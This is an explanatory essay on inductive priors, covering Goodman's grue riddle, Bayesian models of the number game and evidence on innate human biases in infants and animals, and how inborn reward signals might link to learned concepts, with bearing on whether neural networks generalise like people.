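# Evolved human priors and artificial learners: what can be shared, and what a behavioural match leaves unpredictable

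## What is a prior, and why does every learner need one?

A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner, whether a person, an animal or a machine, favour one generalisation over others that fit the same evidence equally well. People owe some of their priors to evolution, which gave them particular ways of seeing and learning and a set of bodily needs. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognisers, get theirs from engineers' design choices and from training, much of it on text, images and video that people made. Researchers disagree about whether a network trained on such material generalises as people do or only gives the same answers on the cases that somebody has checked. The disagreement matters for AI safety because some argue that human values depend on evolved priors. If that is right, a system without those priors might agree with people about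 ordinary situations but disagree with them about new ones.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give a small example of how learners diverge. Someone tells several learners that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asks what other strings might be valid. One learner thinks of the number line and proposes "3,4 -> 5". Another assumes that valid strings share characters with the original and proposes "3,4 -> 3". A third, who reads the arrow as addition, would write "3,4 -> 7". All three answers fit the single example. A second example such as "5,6 -> 7" would rule out addition, but countless other rules would remain, because infinitely many rules fit any finite list of examples and differ elsewhere.

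### Why evidence alone does not settle it

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same difficulty affects even the most ordinary scientific inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates his puzzle with a gemmologist who has examined many emeralds before some time t and found them all green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue. No emerald has to change colour for this to work. Every emerald the gemmologist has examined is therefore both green and grue, so the observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. But the first hypothesis implies that the first emerald examined after t will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue.

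Whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the vocabulary a speaker starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that the word is rigged. Goodman showed this by introducing "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker brought up on "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", and in that language "green" is the word with a date in its definition. The two vocabularies are symmetric, so neither grammar nor meaning marks "green" as the proper word. Appealing to simplicity doesn't solve the problem, because which hypothesis is shorter also depends on the starting vocabulary, and a preference for simple hypotheses is itself a prior.

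Goodman's own solution rests on habit. People have used "green" in many more past predictions than "grue", so "green" is better entrenched, and when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, his rule selects the one with the better entrenched word. This describes how people choose but doesn't guarantee that the choice will succeed, and Goodman, following David Hume, thought it misguided to demand such a guarantee. The solution also doesn't explain how an infant chooses, since an infant has no history of predictions to draw on.

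The mathematical counterpart of the riddle is the no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. According to the theorem, no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other, including guessing, when results are averaged over every possible way the world could be, with equal weight on each. Suppose somebody picks a set of whole numbers between 1 and 100 and reveals only that 10, 30, 60 and 80 belong to it. Each of the other 96 numbers may be in or out, so there are 2^96 possible sets, about 8 × 10^28. Any number not yet revealed, such as 20 or 53, belongs to exactly half of them. A learner who treats all these sets as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about the hidden numbers, and revealing more numbers would not help with those still hidden.

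The theorem gives chaotic worlds the same weight as orderly ones, but nobody has reason to think that the actual world was picked at random from among them. A learner whose prior suits the actual world can do very well in it, so learning is not hopeless. We still need to explain how a learner comes to have such a prior.

In *Natural Kinds* (1969), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine connected Goodman's puzzle with "an innate flair that we have for natural kinds", which are groupings that reflect how the world is organised, such as the chemical elements. He argued that learning requires a sense of similarity that is already in place. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all stimuli seemed equally alike to it, it could never form a habit. Quine credited natural selection with the fit between this sense of similarity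 and the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* quotes his later remark that successful expectation "expedites our elusion of predators and our pursuit of prey".

Quine used the same idea to explain why people agree. Two people looking at a rabbit share no nerve endings and see it from different angles, but scenes that look alike to one generally look alike to the other, so both learn to use "rabbit" for the same animals. He called this a preestablished harmony of similarity standards and traced it to the genes of the species. A neural network has no such ancestry, so if its similarity standards agree with people's, the agreement must have some other cause, such as training on what people have written and photographed.

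Quine acknowledged two limits to his proposal. First, it relies on biology, which is itself a product of induction, so it cannot answer a sceptic who doubts induction. Quine accepted this because he saw no standpoint outside science from which to answer. Second, natural selection favours whatever worked for our ancestors, so some human priors mislead. Colour is vivid to the human eye and helps in finding food, but it is a poor guide to many of the regularities that matter in physics. Human priors can be revised, however, and Quine held that science advanced partly by replacing innate groupings with better ones.

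### Bayes' rule and the number game

Bayes' rule gives these ideas an exact form. It states how strongly a learner should believe a hypothesis h after receiving data X:

P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′)

Here P(h) is the prior probability, how strongly the learner believes h before seeing the data. P(X | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h is true. P(h | X) is the posterior probability, how strongly the learner believes h after seeing the data. The sum in the denominator runs over every hypothesis h′ that the learner considers, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The learner calculates the probability that the answer for a new case is yes by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses under which it is yes.

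The standard illustration is the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum's number game. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) describes it. An unknown computer program generates certain numbers from 1 to 100, and participants see a few of them and judge which others the program is likely to produce. After seeing only 60, they can say little with confidence. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they judge 20 likely and 53 unlikely. After seeing 60, 52, 57 and 55, they judge the reverse.

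Suppose the program draws at random from all the numbers its rule allows. If the rule allows n numbers, each draw has probability 1/n, and four draws have probability (1/n)^4. "Multiples of 10" allows 10 numbers, so the likelihood of 60, 80, 10 and 30 is (1/10)^4, or 1 in 10,000. "Anything from 10 to 80" allows 71 numbers, so the likelihood is (1/71)^4, about 1 in 25 million. The first likelihood is about 2,540 times the second. Four round numbers in a row would be a strange coincidence if any number from 10 to 80 were allowed. After 60 alone the ratio was only 7.1, but each further multiple of 10 within the range multiplied it by 7.1, so a few examples can strongly favour one rule over the other.

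The likelihood cannot do the whole job, however, as a comparison of five hypotheses after the same four numbers makes plain.

| Hypothesis | Numbers allowed | Likelihood relative to "multiples of 10" | Allows 20? | Allows 53? | Allows 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 60 and 80 only | 4 | 39 | no | no | no |
| Multiples of 10 except 90 | 9 | 1.5 | yes | no | no |
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 1 | yes | no | yes |
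| Even numbers | 50 | 1/625 | yes | no | yes |
| Anything from 10 to 80 | 71 | 1/2,541 | yes | yes | no |

Hardly anybody would consider the two hypotheses with the highest likelihood. "Multiples of 10 except 90" resembles "grue" because it fits every example so far but makes an arbitrary exception for a case nobody has observed. A learner who went by likelihood alone would settle on the bare list of four numbers and never generalise. Only a prior that gives such hypotheses little or no weight prevents this.

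Much of a learner's prior lies in which hypotheses it excludes. Tenenbaum's model contains 5,084 hypotheses: mathematical ones (such as odd numbers, multiples and powers) and intervals of every length. The numbers from 1 to 100 form about 1.3 × 10^30 different sets, so the model gives nearly all of them a prior of zero. Because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, no amount of data can raise their probability above zero.

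Take two learners who consider only "multiples of 10" and "anything from 10 to 80". Anna starts with equal belief in both. After the four numbers, she gives the interval a probability of about 0.04%, which practically rules out 53. Ben starts out favouring the interval by 10,000 to 1. The evidence cuts his odds to about 4 to 1, so he still gives 53 about an 80% chance of belonging. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. If an examiner asked them only about 20, 40, 50 and 70, both would say yes with complete confidence, because both hypotheses allow those numbers, and the examiner might conclude that they think alike. The examiner could discover the difference by asking about 53 or 90, each of which only one hypothesis allows.

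More evidence would change Ben's mind. A fifth multiple of 10 between 10 and 80 would lower his belief in the interval to about 36%, and a sixth to about 7%. But evidence reduces a prior's influence only when the competing hypotheses give that evidence different probabilities. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give the same probability to every observation before t, so no number of emeralds observed before t would change a learner's initial preference between them.

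The model only approximates how people judge. After 66 and 78, it gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53, but Lake and colleagues report that people largely miss this hypothesis or find it less compelling. Either people's priors differ from the model's, or their judgements depart from Bayes' rule. A neural network that the same researchers fitted to human answers predicted those answers better than the model did. The formula is still useful for stating what a learner brings to the evidence, whether or not the brain computes it.

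### Human priors in perception, learning and motivation

Some human priors are innate, meaning that they come from how the organism develops and were not learned from the particular experience in question. An innate trait can appear after birth. Human priors, innate or learned, act in perception, learning and motivation.

In perception, priors settle how a sensory signal is interpreted. Many arrangements of surfaces and light sources could produce the same image on the retina. The visual system generally interprets shading as if light came from above, which is why a photograph of a crater can look like a mound when it is upside down. Griffiths and colleagues note that babies seem to have biases toward recognising and tracking objects. Some psychologists propose a set of such early-developing systems, which they call core knowledge.

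In learning, priors affect what a person concludes from what they perceive. Babies seem inclined to infer causal relationships, and young children who hear a new name for an object tend to extend it to things of the same shape, even when the colour or texture differs. Psychologists disagree about whether children have this preference for shape before they learn their first words or acquire it by learning them. If they acquire it, then what a learner takes from one set of experiences serves as the prior for the next, and a prior can be strong without being innate.

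Motivation works through drives, which are innate signals, such as hunger or pain, that make some states rewarding or aversive. Drives can reasonably be called priors because they shape what a person learns, though decision theorists would class them as utility, the value a person places on outcomes, and keep the word "prior" for beliefs. If two people held identical beliefs about what a flame does to skin but only one felt pain, only that one would learn from a burn to keep away from stoves, irons and bonfires. Drives influence which actions experience strengthens, and those actions influence what the person experiences next. Drives also resist evidence in a way that beliefs need not. Learning that sugar is plentiful and bad for the teeth does not stop someone from enjoying it.

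The body also matters to perception. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word "affordance" for a possibility for action that surroundings offer a particular body. A step 40 centimetres high affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby who has just begun to crawl, so describing the step alone is not enough to specify what it affords. Affordances also give people a basis for the kind of similarity Quine had in mind. A tree stump, a low wall and a kitchen chair look quite different, but an adult can sit on all of them. A learner with no body, or a very different one, would need some other reason to group them.

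### Where a network's priors come from

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights, and training changes the weights to reduce errors. Its priors come from its architecture (the layout of the connections), its initial weights, its training data and its optimiser, the procedure that changes the weights. All four can be seen even in a network with just two weights, a and b, which multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, and adds the results. If its only training example is "1,2 -> 3", any weights for which a + 2b = 3 fit perfectly.

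If both weights start at zero, ordinary gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error, stops at a = 0.6 and b = 1.2. The network then outputs 6.6 for the inputs 3 and 4. If the weights start at a = 3 and b = 0, the network already fits, so training changes nothing and the output for 3 and 4 is 9. If the weights start at zero but the optimiser moves both by equal amounts, training ends at a = b = 1, with an output of 7. An architecture in which both inputs share a single weight gives 7 wherever training starts. Adding the training example "1,1 -> 2" also gives 7, since a = b = 1 is then the only fit. Large networks have billions of weights and far more room for solutions that agree on the training examples and differ elsewhere.

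Developers usually train large networks in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict text, images or video. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, pretraining acts as a prior for everything that comes later, just as the starting weights did in the small network. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks that start from random weights.

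They also take the amount of data that language models need as a sign that the models lack priors suited to language, since a learner with such priors should need less. Large language models train on trillions of words or parts of words, at least 10,000 times as many as a human learner, for whom estimates run from 10 million to 100 million words. The comparison is not quite fair, because a child also sees and touches things and talks with other people. After pretraining, the same models can also often learn a new task from a few examples in their input, which suggests that they have acquired strong priors of some kind. Strong priors need not be human ones, as Ben's preference for intervals illustrates.

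How much a difference in priors matters depends on whether the case is familiar. A familiar case, which machine-learning researchers call in-distribution, comes from the same distribution as the training data, with the same kinds of thing in the same proportions. Even a sentence that nobody has written before can be familiar in this sense. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, case comes from a different distribution, though it may look ordinary. For a learner whose examples all date from before t, the next emerald is an unfamiliar case. In practice the boundary is often hard to draw, because few people know in detail what a large model's training data contain.

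## Which priors are humans born with?

Adults bring priors to almost every problem they meet, but it is rarely clear from their behaviour where those priors came from. Nobody is born knowing that keys open doors, but it is much harder to establish whether anybody is born expecting a ball to go on existing behind a screen. The distinction matters for artificial learners because a network might learn from suitable data whatever people learn from experience, while an inherited prior may leave too few traces in the data for a network to recover.

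The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, takes "innate" to mean "unlearned", so an innate trait can still change. Mammals dislike bitter tastes without learning to, yet children who eat broccoli dipped in sugar or peanut butter can come to enjoy it plain. The philosopher of biology Paul Griffiths would rather drop the word. He argues that it conflates three ideas: that a trait develops reliably in many environments, that the whole species has it, and that it is an evolutionary adaptation. Real traits can have one or two of these properties without the rest. Carruthers accepts this, but treats the properties, along with early appearance in infancy, as evidence that a trait is unlearned. The evidence is strongest when several of them occur together.

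### How researchers test for innateness

Newborns have had little time to learn before they are tested, though they have already heard voices in the womb. They also see poorly and tire quickly, so a baby who has a prior may still fail a test for it. If an ability first appears at five months, the baby may have learned it or may have matured. Carruthers concedes that these two possibilities are extremely hard to separate.

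Controlled rearing is a firmer test. An experimenter raises an animal without one kind of experience, such as seeing faces, and checks whether the behaviour develops anyway. If it does, the behaviour doesn't depend on that experience, at least in that species. A negative result is harder to interpret, because long deprivation can damage a system that worked at birth.

Nobody may deliberately deprive a child of an experience, but illness and circumstance sometimes do. Deaf children whose families do not sign invent their own gesture systems, known as home sign. Carruthers reports that these systems have some of the structure of language, with phrases nested inside larger phrases, and that parents often copy the gestures from the child. Home sign is good evidence for an innate drive to communicate but weaker evidence for an innate grammar, since children might organise their gestures using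 more general habits of thought.

Comparing cultures can show that a trait depends on local conditions, but finding a trait in every culture doesn't show that people are born with it, because people everywhere share many experiences. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, give the example of tooth decay, which comes from experience but occurs in every known society because everybody eats.

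Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. A standard formula estimates heritability, the share of the variation in a population that genetic differences account for:

h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

Here r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins and r_DZ that between fraternal twins. In 2017 John Constantino and colleagues recorded where toddlers looked while they watched videos of people. The time spent looking at eyes correlated at 0.91 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins. The formula gives 1.12, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. Either the formula is wrong to assume that genetic effects simply add up, or chance widened the gap between the two correlations. The large gap still suggests that genes influence where toddlers look.

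Heritability concerns differences between people. Nearly everyone is born with two legs, and most people with one leg lost the other through injury or disease, so the heritability of leg number is close to zero even though having two legs is innate. A twin study would likewise miss a prior that every human inherits in the same form.

### Objects, number and agents

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke is the best-known proponent of core knowledge, a proposed set of systems for dealing with objects, agents, number, space and social partners. Much of the evidence comes from experiments that compare how long infants look at possible and impossible events, because infants tend to look longer at events that conflict with their expectations. Researchers have since adapted this kind of test for neural networks.

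Infants' mistakes are often the most informative part of these experiments. Carruthers describes infants who watch a toy duck disappear behind a screen and show no surprise when a toy truck of similar size comes out at the right moment. They seem to track an object's location and speed before they use what kind of thing it is. In another experiment, young children watch someone hide a toy in the corner of a rectangular room with one coloured wall. After being blindfolded and turned around, they search equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite. The children could use the coloured wall to tell these geometrically identical corners apart, but they ignore it. Rats behave in much the same way.

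Infants' sense of number is approximate and depends on ratios. An infant may distinguish 5 things from 10, and 10 from 20, but not 15 from 20. If 10 items go behind a screen and 10 more join them, the infant may look longer when the screen lifts to reveal only 10. Infants also take self-propelled movement, eyes or the pursuit of a goal as signs that something is an agent, and they expect an agent to reach its goal by an efficient route.

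Evidence from looking times is inconclusive. An infant who looks longer at one display has noticed a difference, but may only find that display less familiar. Most of the infants in these experiments are also several months old and have spent hundreds of hours watching objects move. Experiments on chicks can control for this experience. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and showed them moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like the joints of a walking animal, even when the animal was a cat. Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara later found that chicks with no experience of one object hiding another searched behind a screen large enough to conceal the object they were following, rather than one that was too small. A brain can therefore develop some expectations about objects and animals without relevant visual experience.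 This makes the same claim about humans more plausible, but chicks and humans are too distantly related for the evidence to be conclusive.

### Faces and imprinting

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved drawings across the field of view of 40 newborns, whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple face than to follow the same features scrambled. Mark Johnson and colleagues later found a similar preference in other newborns. The preference may not be specific to faces, because Francesca Simion and colleagues found that newborns also prefer non-face patterns with more elements in the upper half. Such a crude preference would still direct babies towards faces, which they could then learn about in more detail.

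Imprinting in chicks is similar. A newly hatched chick follows the first conspicuous moving object it sees and soon prefers it to others, so it can become attached to a red box. But Gabriel Horn, Johnson and others found that chicks with no experience of a hen come to prefer a stuffed hen to an artificial object, and that the arrangement of the head and neck matters most. The chick inherits a rough preference and a rapid form of learning, and it learns from experience which hen is its mother.

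The evidence from monkeys is less consistent. Yoichi Sugita kept infant macaques from seeing any faces for 6 to 24 months and reported in 2008 that they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised three macaques without letting them see faces and reported in 2017 that the animals did not develop the brain areas that normally respond to faces. These monkeys looked at hands more than at faces. The two results may be compatible if an early preference needs experience to sustain it, but the studies were small and used different methods.

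### Snakes, spiders and drop-offs

Infants seem ready to connect snakes with fear before they are afraid of them. In 2009, Judy DeLoache and Vanessa LoBue showed films of snakes and other animals to infants of nine and ten months, who reacted no differently to the snakes. In a second experiment, infants between 7 and 18 months looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice than when they heard a happy one, but the voice made no such difference with films of other animals. Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues found in 2017 that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than at pictures of flowers. Wider pupils indicate arousal, which may be interest rather than fear.

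Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found a similar learning bias in rhesus monkeys. Monkeys raised in a laboratory do not fear snakes, but they learn to fear them by watching another monkey panic at one. When Mineka and Cook edited videos so that the same panic appeared to be a response to flowers, monkeys that watched them did not become afraid of flowers. The monkeys' prior therefore affects how much the same evidence changes their behaviour.

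The classic test of how infants respond to drop-offs, a basic affordance, is the visual cliff, which Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described in 1960. It is a sheet of strong glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far beneath the other. They tested 36 infants between 6 and 14 months old. Of the 27 who moved off the central board, all crossed the shallow side at least once and only three ventured over the deep side. But all of these infants could already crawl. Joseph Campos and colleagues later lowered younger babies over the deep side and measured their heart rates, which tended to slow, a sign of interest, in babies who could not yet move about, and to speed up, a sign of wariness, in those who had experience of crawling or using a wheeled walker.

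In 2013, Kari Kretch and Karen Adolph replaced the glass with a real drop and caught any infant who fell. Experienced crawlers aged 12 months and experienced walkers aged 18 months refused to go over a dangerous edge, but 12-month-olds who had just begun to walk repeatedly stepped off it. A general fear of heights would have protected the new walkers. Infants seem instead to learn which drops they can manage with each way of moving, and to relearn much of this when they start to walk. By contrast, Gibson and Walk found that chicks less than a day old already avoided the deep side.

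### Removing priors from a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much adults rely on such expectations. They built a game in which a figure must collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions of the game that looked different but kept the same underlying structure, and 120 new players tried each version without instructions.

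| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders required an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks hid what objects were | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures in empty space hid where one could walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects looked like something misleading | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textures in empty space, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
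| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the most important prior is that visibly distinct things are worth exploring, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. The differences are smaller than they appear in the table, because the decoy version also hid what objects were and the version without matching platforms also hid affordances. Hiding what objects were added 2.5 minutes to the original time, and the decoys added a further 3.4. Hiding affordances added 2.9 minutes to the original time, and removing similarity added another 2.9.

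The researchers also trained a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, on a smaller game. It needed about 4 million actions, whereas people had needed about 3,000. Hiding meanings, objects or affordances did not significantly affect the agent's performance, so greater visual complexity probably does not explain why people slowed down. Removing similarity nearly doubled the number of actions the agent needed. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which responds to a visual pattern in the same way wherever it appears and so gives the agent something like this one human prior.

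The players were adults, so the experiment measures the priors people bring to a game, not the ones they were born with. The researchers propose a link with infancy by noting that the priors that matter most also appear earliest in development. This is weak evidence, because four priors can fall into only 24 possible orders, and the version without meanings did not differ significantly from the version without affordances. They also cite Kretch and Adolph for the claim that infants cannot tell a step from a cliff until 18 months, but the experienced crawlers in that study could at 12 months.

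Priors can also mislead. When the researchers put a princess in plain view and hid rewards elsewhere, 30 players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Helpers and hinderers

If infants had moral priors, the case for an evolved basis of human values would be much stronger. In a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, infants watched a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. A second character then pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the second and third characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the one that had helped. Many people took this as evidence that humans begin to judge others before they can speak.

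Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success, so ManyBabies, a collaboration of infant laboratories, ran a much larger version called ManyBabies 4. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results. Teams in 37 laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. In the paper as first published, before a 2025 correction, 49.34% of the infants in the social condition chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

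If about half of the 567 infants were in the social condition, the margin of error was roughly six percentage points, so a preference close to the original 93% is very unlikely in infants tested this way. The ManyBabies team concludes that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, does not exist at this age, or develops later. The result covers only the hill scene and does not rule out other early moral tendencies, but it removes the best-known evidence for them.

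### Does "innate" end the inquiry too early?

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman published the classic objection to claims of innateness in 1953, in a critique of Konrad Lorenz's theory of instinct. Lehrman argued that calling a behaviour innate seems to explain it but discourages people from studying how it develops. An animal raised alone is still exposed to other influences, so a researcher must ask exactly what it has been isolated from. He cited Zing-Yang Kuo's observations of chick embryos, whose heads move with the heartbeat days before hatching. Kuo thought these movements helped to form the pecking that looks fully instinctive in a newly hatched chick.

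Gilbert Gottlieb's later work on ducklings strengthens Lehrman's objection. Ducklings that have never met their mother prefer the maternal call of their own species. Gottlieb found that they lost this preference if he prevented them from hearing themselves and other ducklings call before hatching. The preference is unlearned in the sense that the ducklings have never heard the mother's call, but it depends on hearing duckling calls. Carruthers's definition leaves it unclear whether this counts as learning. Lehrman's objection does not rule out the narrower claim that a preference develops without a particular experience, which is also easier to test.

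Researchers have used the Müller-Lyer illusion to test whether even basic perception depends on culture. In the illusion, a line with fins that splay outwards at its ends looks longer than an equal line with arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. The effect was large among students in Evanston, Illinois, much weaker in many other societies, and almost absent among the San of southern Africa. The researchers suggested that people learn the illusion from the right-angled corners of carpentered buildings.

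Amir and Firestone argue that this explanation is almost certainly wrong. Guppies raised among gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food, and then chose the line with splayed fins when the lines were equal. In a 2015 study, nine children in India aged 8 to 16 saw the illusion within hours of seeing clearly for the first time, after surgeons removed cataracts they had been born with. If each child had guessed once, the chance of all nine answers matching the illusion would have been 1 in 512. People blind from birth also experience the illusion when they touch raised lines. But a much earlier patient, who regained his sight in middle age after being blind since infancy, largely failed to see such illusions.

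They also find problems in the original comparison. Segall's team excluded more than half of the participants in some groups, and including everyone would have moved the Zulu results closer to the Western ones. South African miners, who worked in entirely artificial surroundings, were among the least susceptible. Experience may still alter the illusion's strength. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion*, a study of children aged 4 to 17, found that the illusion was stronger in those visually impaired from birth and weakened with age. If seeing buildings produced the illusion, one would expect roughly the opposite.

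Other figures also provide evidence of cultural influence. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, compared people in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. They report profound differences in how these groups see other figures, including the café wall illusion, in which offset rows of tiles make parallel lines look slanted. If the differences hold up, experience can change some visual priors much more than others, and results for one illusion are weak evidence about the rest.

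### Which candidates have the best support?

The case for innateness is strongest for basic drives. Sweet tastes attract mammals and bitter ones repel them without training, and pain is unpleasant from the start. Some drives also come with their own ways of learning. Carruthers notes that a person who vomits just once can become unable to face the chicken they ate the night before, whereas learning to like a new taste can take many attempts. Genes would still need some further way to get from such simple signals to anything as abstract as a value.

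The evidence is also good for early biases in attention, such as newborns' preference for face-like patterns, and for some basic capacities to track objects and estimate number. The Müller-Lyer illusion probably belongs with these. For snakes, the evidence favours an innate bias in learning over an innate fear. Richer forms of core knowledge remain disputed because infants have months in which they could learn them. Innate grammar is also disputed. An innate general fear of heights is poorly supported by the data, and an innate preference for helpers now has little support.

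The evidence is therefore strongest for simple priors that steer attention and learning, and weakest for fully formed knowledge or judgement. If human values depend on evolved priors, those priors probably shape them through years of learning in a human body and society.

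## How do innate priors shape learned human values?

Newborns can taste sugar and feel pain, but they have no concept of a promise, a funeral or a reputation. Most adults care about all three. If evolved priors underlie human values, something has to connect simple inborn signals to concepts that a child learns years later.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that it is hard for genes to connect innate circuits to learned concepts. Genes can wire a detector to the senses because nerve fibres from the eyes, tongue and skin reach the brain in predictable places. For example, a circuit that receives signals from the retina could trigger a reward in response to anything resembling a baby's face. But a child learns the concept of death from experience, probably in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Turner assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out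 more or less random. If so, the neurons that come to represent death will differ from one child to the next, and genes cannot specify in advance a circuit that connects them to fear.

AI developers face the same obstacle. If they want a network to value trees, they cannot write a program before training that will find the concept of a tree in the trained network, because nobody knows in advance which connections will encode it.

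Turner extends the argument to thoughts about family, status, cheating and money already spent. He accepts that genes influence how people think about all of these, but doubts that any inborn circuit detects the thoughts themselves. He concludes that at least one of three things must be true:

- Genes overcame the obstacle in a way that AI developers could copy.
- Genes overcame it in a way that developers cannot copy.
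- Genes do not directly reach most abstract concepts.

Turner favours the third. On this view, genes hard-code only fairly simple machinery: the brain's overall layout, its learning rules, settings such as how fast each region learns, and some reward circuits. He first put the chance that genes directly reach several interesting kinds of thought below 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion with another researcher, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's critique of instinct. That critique is weak support for so low a figure, because it gives a reason to keep studying how a behaviour develops but doesn't show which kinds of development are possible.

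### Can a search replace a fixed address?

Turner's argument is strongest against the idea of a circuit that detects a concept in one fixed place. In people blind from birth, areas that normally handle vision take on other functions, so the concept of a person probably forms somewhere unusual. A circuit reading from the usual place would miss it, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. Critics reply that large-scale maps of the brain reveal little about how it encodes a concept, so the relevant connections may not have moved.

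Genes might also pick out a concept by its properties. Suppose they encoded a few rough tests that the concept of a tree would pass. Once the brain had learned about the world, the neurons that did best on all the tests would represent trees well enough. Tests for death could pick out whatever follows severe injury, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves a creature unable to act. They wouldn't need to define death exactly, and a person who believed in ghosts would still have a concept that passed them.

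Turner answers that injury and helplessness are learned concepts too, so each test has the original problem. Fear of death may not need its own circuit. Children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't a long sleep, and adults have reason to avoid death because it would prevent nearly everything else they want.

### A teacher inside the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed how inborn signals could become attached to learned concepts without having to locate those concepts. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes the proposal in the magazine Asterisk. Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the striatum (a structure beneath it), starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed from birth. It produces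 reflexes and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning part.

The steering part of the brain does some of its own sensory processing. One of its structures, the superior colliculus, can respond to movement, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene. The steering part also produces rewards long before there is any effect on survival or reproduction. Food, warmth, play and company are rewarding in themselves, so a young animal can learn from them early enough to use what it learns.

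Marblestone illustrates the remaining difficulty with the shame he would feel if he made a mistake in front of a scientist he admired. The steering part produces much of that feeling but has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors, perhaps hundreds or thousands of them, each of which learns to predict one signal from the steering part. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples:

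1. A baby is born with a circuit that produces laughter when there are mild signs of danger but no serious threat, as in tickling.
2. A Thought Assessor receives input from many neurons in the learning part and tries to predict when the laughter will come.
3. Connections from neurons that improve the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken.
4. As the child learns about teasing, embarrassment and jokes, neurons that represent them become useful predictors.
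5. Those learned concepts can then set off the inborn reaction, even when nobody is tickling anybody.

A simple rule from learning theory shows how the third step could work, though Byrnes's proposal doesn't depend on this particular rule. Let the prediction be the sum of the weights of all the neurons that are active. After each event, every active neuron's weight changes by

Δw = η × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 if it did not, V is the prediction, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose one neuron is active when a parent is teasing and another whenever the parent is in the room. Both weights start at 0, and η is 0.5. The parent teases and the child laughs, so both weights rise to 0.5. The parent then sits quietly and the child doesn't laugh, so the "parent in the room" weight falls to 0.25. After one more round of each, the teasing weight is 0.625 and the other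 about 0.19. With further repetition they approach 1 and 0. The inborn circuit has become linked to the concept of teasing, although nothing in the genes specified which neuron would represent it.

A chain of such steps can lead to quite abstract concepts. In 2012, Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman built a computer model that starts with a detector for one thing setting another in motion. The thing that causes the motion is usually a hand, so the detector supplies examples from which the model can learn what hands look like. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so the model can then use hands to learn to judge where somebody is looking.

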